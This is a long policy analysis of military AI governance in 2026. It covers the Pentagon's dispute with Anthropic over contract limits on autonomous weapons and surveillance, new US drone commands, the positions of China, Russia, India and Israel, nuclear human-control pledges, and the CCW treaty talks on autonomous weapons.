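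A contract clause that requires only "lawful" use sets a low threshold for autonomous weapons, because no American statute prohibits them and the senior review is required only by Pentagon policy. The Pentagon must still follow its own directive when it uses a supplier's model. But if it weakened the directive, a supplier with this clause would have no contractual ground to object.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a military contract worth up to $200 million that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The Pentagon turned to other companies, and by May it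 had agreements with eight of them to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet.

The Pentagon argued that no company should dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. Voters can remove a president and the president can dismiss a commander, but neither voters nor commanders choose a company's chief executive. A supplier's restrictions might also interrupt an operation, and a force with eight suppliers could have to follow eight sets of rules. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. They therefore considered the limits unnecessary and saw the remaining question as who had the authority to impose them.

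Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in a public statement in February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that a company should not knowingly supply a product that would endanger troops and civilians. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because AI can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered data that the government can legally buy.

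The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. The Pentagon's argument is about who has the authority to decide, while Anthropic's is about whether the product works and whether the law is adequate. A developer knows how its model tends to fail, but may know little about the weapon that uses it or the classified tests. On weapons, the Pentagon can reasonably reply that three officials outside the programme must check whether the weapon is reliable, as long as the senior review exists. It has no similar reply on surveillance, which the directive does not cover. A supplier's limit is also weak protection for the public, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that does not impose one. Nguyen argued that Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance in law, rather than leaving them to companies or the executive branch alone.

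Memorandum 11 extended the Pentagon's position to the rest of the national security agencies. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can allow an exception to this rule for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require the same personal report when an agency fields a high-risk system.

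The courts have given each side a victory. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in Northern California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Lin blocked the wider measures, which required federal agencies to cut ties with the company and military contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

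On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It did not overturn Lin's ruling, because the Washington court was deciding a separate challenge and does not hear appeals from California. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not how much autonomy a weapon should have.

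### New offices for unmanned systems

The Pentagon has also been concentrating authority over drones. In the summer of 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* created a "single joint integrator" for unmanned and autonomous programmes. This manager reports to the deputy secretary and directs how the department develops, buys, fields and sustains such systems. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*, the manager's authority excludes some programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters.

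The arrangement makes it easier to identify who is responsible when a drone programme goes wrong, but it also brings the people who want to field drones closer to those who may have to reject them. The deputy secretary supervises the new manager and can also waive the senior review. The under secretary for research and engineering, who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, provides administrative support to the manager's office. Neither link prevents an honest review, but reviewers would be more independent if they did not share responsibility for delivering drones quickly.

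Hegseth announced a larger change on 30 September, a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army, Navy and other services' usual powers to buy equipment and train people. American combatant commands usually fight with the troops and equipment the services give them. According to Vincent, Hegseth wants to link buying with operations so that troops and engineers can adapt equipment together, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

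A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and the team's two leaders report directly to Hegseth. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes their memo of 30 November, which sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo gives the command the job of rapidly building affordable unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention reviewing weapons or stopping unsafe ones.

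As described so far, the command would add management but not oversight. It could also remove a check, because a command that develops and uses its own drones would have fewer handovers like those in Britain, where the receiving officer has to accept the risk. Directive 3000.09 would still apply, so A would need the same approvals whichever organisation built it.

Congress could make the command more than a management reform by demanding an independent safety office or regular reports on failures. It has leverage because a new combatant command needs legislation and the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander. But according to the memo, without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Reshaping Defense* (Cancian, 2026) expected Hegseth's initiatives to face a long process, with bipartisan support for some and opposition to others.

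### The REAIM summit and the 2023 declaration

The United States did not sign the *Pathways to Action* at the REAIM summit in February 2026, and American officials do not appear to have published their reasons. The nearest thing to an explanation is a statement about AI in general from September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position helps to explain why the United States voted against further UN talks that winter, but it is a weaker explanation for not signing the REAIM text, which was voluntary and gave no international body any control.

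The administration's domestic policy suggests a more specific reason for not signing. A month before the summit, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to remove obstacles to AI, while the REAIM text encouraged states to consider risk assessments before deployment and again before use. Signing would have given allies and campaigners a list of practices to judge American programmes against. China's refusal to sign fits the administration's complaint that rivals accept fewer limits, but it cannot alone explain the change in the American position, because China also refused to adopt the Seoul blueprint in 2024, when the United States did adopt it.

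The United States has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement of the 2023 declaration, but the White House no longer has a published order requiring American forces to follow it. The 2024 White House framework required military uses of AI to "adhere to the principles and measures" of the declaration, and the Biden memorandum directed American diplomats to promote them. Trump rescinded those instructions, and Memorandum 11 does not mention the declaration.

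For weapons like A, the government can still cite the senior review as evidence that it follows paragraph C, the declaration's commitment on senior officials. For B, it has less to cite now that the framework is gone, and it might have to rely on the ordinary chain of command. Steene and Jenks did not think that was enough to meet the commitment.

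## China, Russia, India and Israel

China, Russia, India and Israel have each not joined at least one of the shared texts, and publicly they also rely mostly on the chain of command. China has not endorsed the 2023 declaration and did not adopt the documents from Seoul or A Coruña. Russia rejects the REAIM process altogether. India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but did not adopt its blueprint, though Israel later endorsed the 2023 declaration.

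China, Russia, India and Israel sent their views to the UN Secretary-General, whose office published them in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Each wrote that people must control military AI or take responsibility for it, but none identified the office that approves a new system. This kind of detail need not be secret, since South Korea identified its Defence Data and AI Committee, set up in 2024, in the same report as its defence ministry's highest decision-making body on military AI.

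### China's demand for human control

In its reply, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a "people-centered approach" in which humans bear final responsibility and relevant weapons stay under human control. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that this control should apply at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

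Taken literally, control at all times would rule out example A, the drone that hunts for radar vehicles and attacks them without further approval. The ban that China has proposed is much narrower. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that it would apply only to weapons with all of the following features:

- They are lethal.
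- They are fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene while they operate.
- Nobody can terminate them.
- Their effects are indiscriminate.
- They evolve in ways that people do not control.

A is lethal, and perhaps nobody can intervene after launch. But the ban would not cover it, because it attacks only emissions that match its library and does not change the library in flight. China would instead require "appropriate" human involvement, which could mean only the limits a commander sets before launch.

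Mako argues that this threshold protects many of the weapons China is developing. *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Mako's later article for the Lieber Institute, reports that in March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated a swarm in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company claimed that the drones could distinguish targets and divide the work among themselves. An official could say that the operator controlled all 96 throughout, or that nobody could have supervised so many attacks. China's published statements do not settle which is right.

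Chinese officials have said less about software like example B, which ranks targets for an officer to approve. In March 2026 a journalist asked the defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, objecting to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". That objection could apply to B, because a ranking can influence an officer who formally makes every decision. But Jiang was criticising the United States and did not say how much influence would be excessive, or who in China would judge it.

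China also recommends testing AI according to its level of risk and managing it in tiers. This resembles the British system of grades, except that China leaves each country to write its own rules and does not assign an approving official to any tier.

### Why China prefers the UN

In its published statements, China objects to texts like the 2023 declaration mainly because of who writes them. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that "exclusive" rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that every country accepts. It wants the UN to play the central role. Chinese diplomats have also long argued that the strongest countries should show restraint. When ambassador Li Song presented China's position paper on military AI in 2021, he opposed using the technology to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South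 China Morning Post.

Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations held in 2025. Many states there said they would rather hold talks between governments inside the UN than in outside initiatives such as REAIM.

China still takes part in the REAIM summits. Li Chijiang, an arms control official, led its delegation to A Coruña in February 2026 and said China would avoid an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent, according to the official account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That account does not explain why China declined to sign the declaration.

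Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested several reasons, which Geopolitechs also summarised. Jin thought that the principle of "responsible use" was too vague, that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and that China, which was catching up quickly, wanted to keep its freedom to develop new systems. These reasons may reflect official thinking, but they are a journalist's analysis. The complaint about vagueness is also somewhat at odds with the official position, because Shen and Li both called for responsible military use of AI.

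China and the US-led group disagree less about principles than their separate texts suggest. China could accept most of paragraph C, the declaration's commitment on senior officials, without changing its own practices, and the larger obstacle is that the United States wrote the text.

### What scholars infer about Party control

Outsiders have to infer much of the Chinese approval process from how the state works. In *Compliance by Design III*, Mako describes a defence industry dominated by a few huge state-owned companies, where Communist Party committees shape strategic priorities. A national policy called military-civil fusion also draws universities and private technology firms into weapons programmes.

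Chinese law requires the State Council (the country's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission to approve exports of military items. Xi Jinping chairs the commission, which commands the armed forces. One could reasonably infer that the commission or one of its departments also approves important new weapons for China's own forces. However, China does not publish detailed procedures for its legal reviews of weapons, and neither its UN reply nor Mako's account identifies who decides whether to field an AI system.

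Tight central control could make oversight stronger or weaker. Mako accepts that a top-down system could, in theory, impose the same legal standards on every laboratory and factory, but argues that military priorities often come first in practice. Evidence for either view is limited because secrecy hides both the system's failures and any weapons its leaders rejected.

### Russia's case for national discretion

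Russia accepts that people are always responsible for decisions to use force, but argues that each state should choose its own forms of control. In its reply to the Secretary-General, it says that direct control "need not be the only option" and lists eight other or complementary methods, including more reliable design, realistic tests, trained operators, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time. Russia even counts monitoring a weapon's manufacture as a form of control.

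This argument resembles Australia's, which holds that controls at many stages can add up to enough control overall. Russia differs by rejecting any international standard for how much is enough. It considers "meaningful human control" and similar phrases political terms without legal force. In a working paper for the June 2026 talks, the Russian Federation (2026) also stressed that Article 36, the treaty provision on legal reviews, does not oblige a state to disclose the results.

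Russia is more specific than China about who may exercise control. It says in its reply that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" should be able to change how a weapon operates or shut it down. An upper-level control system could be a command post staffed by officers, but the wording also allows for software that supervises other software. If Russia means software, no person would need to be available to stop an attack.

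Russia clearly assigns responsibility to a person, the official who gives a weapon its task and orders its use. This official must understand how the weapon works, decide whether it is suitable and plan how to use it. If an officer sent A to search a province, that officer would be responsible for the choice. Russia thus assigns responsibility at a stage that paragraph C does not cover.

However, the official who orders an attack may be fairly junior, and Russia has not named anyone more senior who must approve a weapon with AI before it enters service. In 2022, its armed forces adopted a policy on developing and using such weapons, according to Russia's own English version of the reply. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes the policy as internal guidelines on human accountability. Neither document explains which offices would approve a weapon under the policy.

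### Russia's objections to the shared texts

Russia calls the REAIM summits "destructive" because a limited group of countries drafts standards there and may then try to impose them on everyone else. It also rejects the idea of "responsible" use, asking who decides whether a state's conduct is responsible and by what criteria.

The supporters of paragraph C did not authorise anyone to interpret it, so they have no good answer to that question. But Russia's alternative makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether controls exist if every state chooses its own and may keep its legal reviews secret. Russia's objections are also inconsistent. In its working paper, Russia dismisses reliability as too subjective for international discussion, yet lists "increasing reliability" first among its own methods of control.

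Russia wants talks to continue in the group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It would also accept talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, but it opposes a new UN working group, partly because of the cost. Russia told the Secretary-General that it welcomed the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI, although it had voted against the resolution.

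Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures at the June 2026 meeting, the first on military AI under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend. In November, governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to continue the talks but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This outcome was fairly close to what Russia had requested.

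### India and Israel

India says it is committed to the responsible use of military AI and calls human judgment and oversight "essential". It supports international efforts to regulate military AI, provided the rules address how militaries use AI rather than the technology itself, respect national jurisdiction, and do not restrict access to technology for development. These conditions may help explain why India did not adopt the Seoul blueprint, but the government does not appear to have published its reasons.

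India's nearest equivalent to an approval procedure is a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, which it was still developing when it replied to the UN. The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. An official could use them to question the test results for A or B. In describing the framework, India did not identify that official or say what happens if a system fails the evaluation.

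Israel is the only one of the four to have endorsed the 2023 declaration. In April 2025 it told the UN that it had recently done so and repeated paragraph C almost word for word. The declaration ends with "such weapon systems", but Israel wrote "weapon systems involving such capabilities", which resolves part of an ambiguity in the original. "Such capabilities" most naturally means AI with high-consequence applications, so a weapon would not need senior oversight merely because it contained some AI.

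Israel's reply doesn't set a threshold for high consequences or specify the officials' ranks. It calls for legal reviews, appropriate care by personnel and a responsible chain of human command. It doesn't mention training to reduce automation bias, which the declaration includes and which would matter a great deal for B. That measure still applies to Israel because it endorsed the whole declaration.

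Israel has not clearly explained in public why it did not adopt the Seoul blueprint. Its votes since then suggest growing caution about UN talks. It voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI but against the next one in 2025. On the separate resolutions about autonomous weapons, it moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin suggest this second shift probably had several causes, including the change of American administration, geopolitical tensions and Israel's views on the text.

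In the talks on autonomous weapons, the chair suggested "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a common standard, and most governments supported it. India and Israel asked whether it would require control during design, deployment and use. The answer would affect senior officials. If the standard applied to design, someone at headquarters would have to show that the weapon's designers had met it, but if it applied only to use, a government could leave the whole duty to the commander who launches the weapon.

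### Who would approve examples A and B

The Secretary-General had asked mainly about military AI other than autonomous weapons, which includes software like B, but the four governments wrote much more about control over weapons than about control over advice. Their policies give some idea of how they would treat each example, but very little idea of who would approve it.

| Country | Published policy on A | Published policy on B | Who approves development or fielding |
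|---|---|---|---|
| China | Weapons must stay under human control, but the proposed ban would not cover A | Manage AI according to risk | Not published; for an important weapon, the Central Military Commission is a reasonable guess |
| Russia | The official who orders A's use is responsible, and limits on targets, time and area count as control | Use AI to help people make decisions | Not published |
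| India | Human judgment and oversight are essential | The same, with an evaluation framework under development | Not published |
| Israel | Senior officials oversee A if its applications are high-consequence | The same test applies | "Senior officials", without ranks or a procedure |

In its reply, Russia recommends prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions, as one way to reduce the risks of AI weapons. By this reasoning, such AI is the cautious choice because an officer still makes the decision. Russia does not address how much time or independent information that officer should have.

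Israel makes the Harpy, which A is modelled on, so someone there has presumably approved such a weapon at least once. Israel's UN reply contains no information about that person's rank or the evidence they saw. Reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza may show how officers use software like B, but they are a different kind of evidence from a published approval procedure.

China, Russia, India and Israel may have strict internal reviews that they do not publish. But their critics have almost nothing to compare the governments' conduct with, whereas critics of the Pentagon can use its published list of officials and requirements.

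### Human decisions on nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

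The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in their joint statement of 2022. They committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, in the wording of the Secretary-General's report.

Suppose software analyses satellite and radar data and warns a president that missiles will arrive within minutes. If the president orders a response, that satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even if nobody checked the warning. The 2022 commitment also covers "informing" the decision, so it would require people to be involved in producing the warning.

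Neither promise specifies a rank, so a decision by a junior officer would satisfy both. The required level is still clear because nuclear-armed states had already reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for their most senior leaders. In the United States it belongs to the president. China's 2025 white paper describes its nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission. The leaders in Lima therefore had to agree only that software should not replace the people who already held this authority.

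Russia made no separate pledge on nuclear weapons in its 2025 reply or its 2026 working paper. Its general principle that humans remain responsible for the use of force would presumably cover them, but so would its claim that each state may choose its own forms of control. This makes the principle a weaker assurance than the Lima statement.

The Lima promise was probably easier to make because it required little of either government. No leader wants to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, and the decision is so rare that keeping a person in charge requires few extra staff. Human control is harder to maintain with A, because a drone that must wait for approval may be useless when the enemy jams its communications, and a military that wants to launch hundreds of drones may not have enough operators.

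Each side also gains directly from the other's restraint over nuclear weapons. An American president benefits if a Chinese leader, rather than a computer, decides how to respond to a false alarm. A rival gains less from knowing that a senior official approved drone A, because the drone may work exactly as intended and still destroy the rival's radars.

Biden and Xi were also able to make their promise without defining AI, choosing a forum or allowing inspections, all of which have caused disputes elsewhere. Negotiations involving many countries have been harder. A nuclear measure was dropped from the 2023 declaration, and neither China nor any other nuclear-armed state supported Mexico's 2025 UN resolution.

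The Secretary-General has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision about using nuclear weapons. According to Klare, many participants at the June 2026 meeting in Geneva called for the same thing. Participants did not reach consensus on new measures for military AI, but they largely agreed that further consultations would be useful.

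## Binding rules and human control over each attack

Russia wants every state to choose its own forms of human control over weapons. Austria, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons take almost the opposite view. They hold that a senior official's approval cannot replace a person's judgement close to the attack, and that a government should not be the only judge of its own oversight. Their argument has four steps:

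1. The law of armed conflict requires people to make judgements about particular attacks.
2. An official who approves a weapon months earlier cannot make those judgements.
3. Rules therefore have to limit how forces use the weapon, as well as how a ministry approves it.
4. Those rules should be international and binding, because otherwise each government decides for itself what they require.

Opponents reply that officials can settle the important questions in advance by setting the types of target, the area, the duration and the rules for an attack. This argument is much stronger for some targets and places than for others.

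### What counts as one attack

Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on states and people, not machines, as the UN expert group on autonomous weapons recognised in a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

The United States denies that these duties add up to a requirement of human control. According to Reaching Critical Will, it told the UN talks that "human control" is a new term, that existing law does not require it, and that governments understand it in different ways. The United States would rather spell out existing duties and measures that help forces to meet them. The drafting history gives the US position some support. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the group's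 chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved human control from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

Whether a human has judged each attack depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends example A, the drone that hunts radar vehicles without further approval, over an area for three hours, and it destroys five of them. If the whole flight is one attack, the commander could weigh the expected harm before launch and arguably do everything the law requires. If each strike is a separate attack, nobody judged any of the five. Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target, so there is a limit to what one judgement can cover. But the law does not set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

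The law requires a human judgement about an attack, but it doesn't clearly require a person to look at each target. Treaty supporters who want that requirement need a new rule.

### What an official can know beforehand

In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the campaign group Article 36 traces the problem to the general "target profile" that an autonomous weapon attacks. The person who launches the weapon does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike, and an official who approved the model a year earlier knows even less.

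Officials can nevertheless decide months ahead that tanks, warships and military radars are legitimate targets, because these are "military objectives by nature". Other objects may be legitimate targets only for a time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. An instruction to attack such buses could be lawful when issued and still lead to a massacre a few hours later.

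An official who approves a weapon months ahead cannot know who will be near each target when it strikes. Suppose an enemy has 100 radar vehicles in a province, 95 on open ground and five beside houses. An official might correctly estimate that the average strike will harm few civilians, and approve attacks on all 100. The five attacks beside houses could still be unlawful, and the approval would not identify them. An officer who looked at each target could call those five off. A rule that kept the weapon away from houses could also prevent them, as long as the map was accurate and no displaced families had moved into the fields.

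Limits set in advance are weakest when the target is a person. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is immediately protected from attack, and limits on where and when a weapon operates cannot account for that change. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

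The case for relying on earlier approval is strongest when someone has already picked the particular target. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that once the people planning an attack have determined the specific target, a human has made the critical judgement, whenever the strike takes place. That seems right for a missile on its way to a chosen bridge, although civilians may still drive onto the bridge. The objection to relying on earlier approval therefore applies mainly to weapons that forces send against a type of target.

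### Who should set the limits

Anyone who gives the reply about advance limits accepts much of the treaty supporters' case. If A is acceptable because of restrictions on place and time, those restrictions have to apply on every flight. A minister who approved A for open country has little control over its use if a brigade can later send it over a town.

Governments on both sides, including Russia and the United States, accept such restrictions in some form. They still disagree about whether an international rule should require them and who decides when they are strict enough.

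Austria wants to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which it told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 could undermine international law (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If every national standard is equally valid, other governments cannot object to a weak one. In den Bosch told Reuters, as ThePrint reported, that some governments also see gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals but a machine selects the target. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only for weapons they meaningfully control.

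States would still assess themselves under a treaty like the current drafts. Under the December 2025 draft, each state would investigate possible violations through "internal mechanisms" and share its practices on legal review only if it wished. The draft provides for no inspectors and no outside body to interpret it. Turkey went further on the last day of the expert group's talks, putting on record that states need not share source code or training data.

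Binding rules would still let another government call a breach illegal, not merely irresponsible, and courts in some countries could apply the rules. But outsiders would usually learn of a breach only after a strike had gone wrong, if at all. Treaty supporters have a stronger argument for common limits than for the claim that a treaty would stop governments from judging their own compliance.

### What Austria and the Red Cross propose

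Austria endorsed the 2023 declaration and helps lead its oversight group, but it also wants a binding protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". These positions are compatible because the declaration is voluntary and covers how states develop and deploy military AI in general, while the protocol would restrict how forces use autonomous weapons.

Austria's submission to the UN Secretary-General divided the subject in much the same way. It asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but recommended safeguards and exchanges of good practice for cyber operations, decision-support software and most other military AI. It suggested that the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, might be a useful model because it sets rules according to risk.

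Endorsing the declaration carries some risk for Austria, because a government that opposes a treaty can argue that voluntary commitments are enough. But refusing to endorse it would hardly have brought a treaty closer, and a ministry whose senior officials already review its weapons would find binding limits easier to apply.

The ICRC has proposed more specific limits. It accepted the expert group's July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations, and asked governments to add two provisions:

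- A ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people.
- A restriction on the remaining autonomous weapons, so that forces could use them only against military objectives by nature.

The proposed ban extends beyond the battlefield. The ICRC fears that police would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them. The restriction on objects appeared in earlier versions of the chair's text, including the December draft, but was gone by July.

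Such prohibitions would take some decisions away from senior officials. The three American officials who review autonomous weapons can currently approve one that attacks people if it passes their checks, but under the ICRC's proposal no official could approve it.

Human Rights Watch wants an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. In January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it objected that the draft told states to provide control without making clear that they must not use a weapon that lacks it. It also objected that the chair had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. By July the draft again contained a similar requirement.

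Support for binding rules has grown, although the counts measure different things. In 2023, fourteen delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and Palestine, submitted a draft protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the chair's text. A year later, more than 70 states accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

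### Command and control in the UN text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the expert group adopted by consensus a report containing a "set of elements" for a possible instrument.

Paragraph 25 of the report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without its operator taking part. According to the United Nations transcript of the group's last day, In den Bosch stressed that capability is what matters. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

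In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It applies where the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the system chooses within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction, so negotiators would also face the problem of the swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

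The fullest public wording on command and control is in the December 2025 draft. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures including these:

- Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and considers the ethics.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself.
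- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

Other provisions covered legal reviews, realistic tests, automation bias and training for everyone in the chain of command. The draft also required states to ensure that individuals are accountable for how forces use these weapons. But it reserved no decision for a senior official. A state could comply by having a captain assess the legal obligations, provided the captain belonged to a responsible chain of command and had the necessary training.

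Governments argued over the wording on human judgement and control until the end of the negotiations. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March several states pressed for binding language requiring human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, which would have covered the officials who approve its development. In September, negotiators replaced the longer phrase with "control and human judgment". A United Nations transcript records that Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged governments that week not to weaken the paragraph containing the chain of command.

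In den Bosch called the adopted elements "a monumental result" and told the preparatory meeting that they include a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it. Austria was less satisfied, saying that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the result did not reflect all the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiations.

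States also agreed on the wording while disagreeing about what it requires. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal duties, that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law, and that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use. Turkey read the passage on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand. The text does not clearly exclude this reading, which repeats the earlier argument for advance limits.

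### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

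A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW's consensus rule gave opponents a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the only detailed public account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, though news reports agree with it on the outcome.

According to Løvold, during the last night the proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

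The parties adopted this weaker mandate on 21 November. The expert group will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is complete, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, since diplomats will still argue over a text line by line. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so a mandate to draft the instrument itself is a step forward. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because governments could now fulfil the mandate by spending two years writing a guide to existing law.

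Russia argues that existing law already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has shown why they need extra restrictions. It also sees large advantages in autonomous weapons, which it believes could reduce the harm that the law of armed conflict exists to prevent. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions and warned about terms that governments interpret differently. That warning is fair, since governments interpreted "senior officials" and "high-consequence applications" differently in the 2023 declaration. But it is a reason to write precise limits, such as a maximum number of attacks per flight, rather than to leave the limits voluntary.

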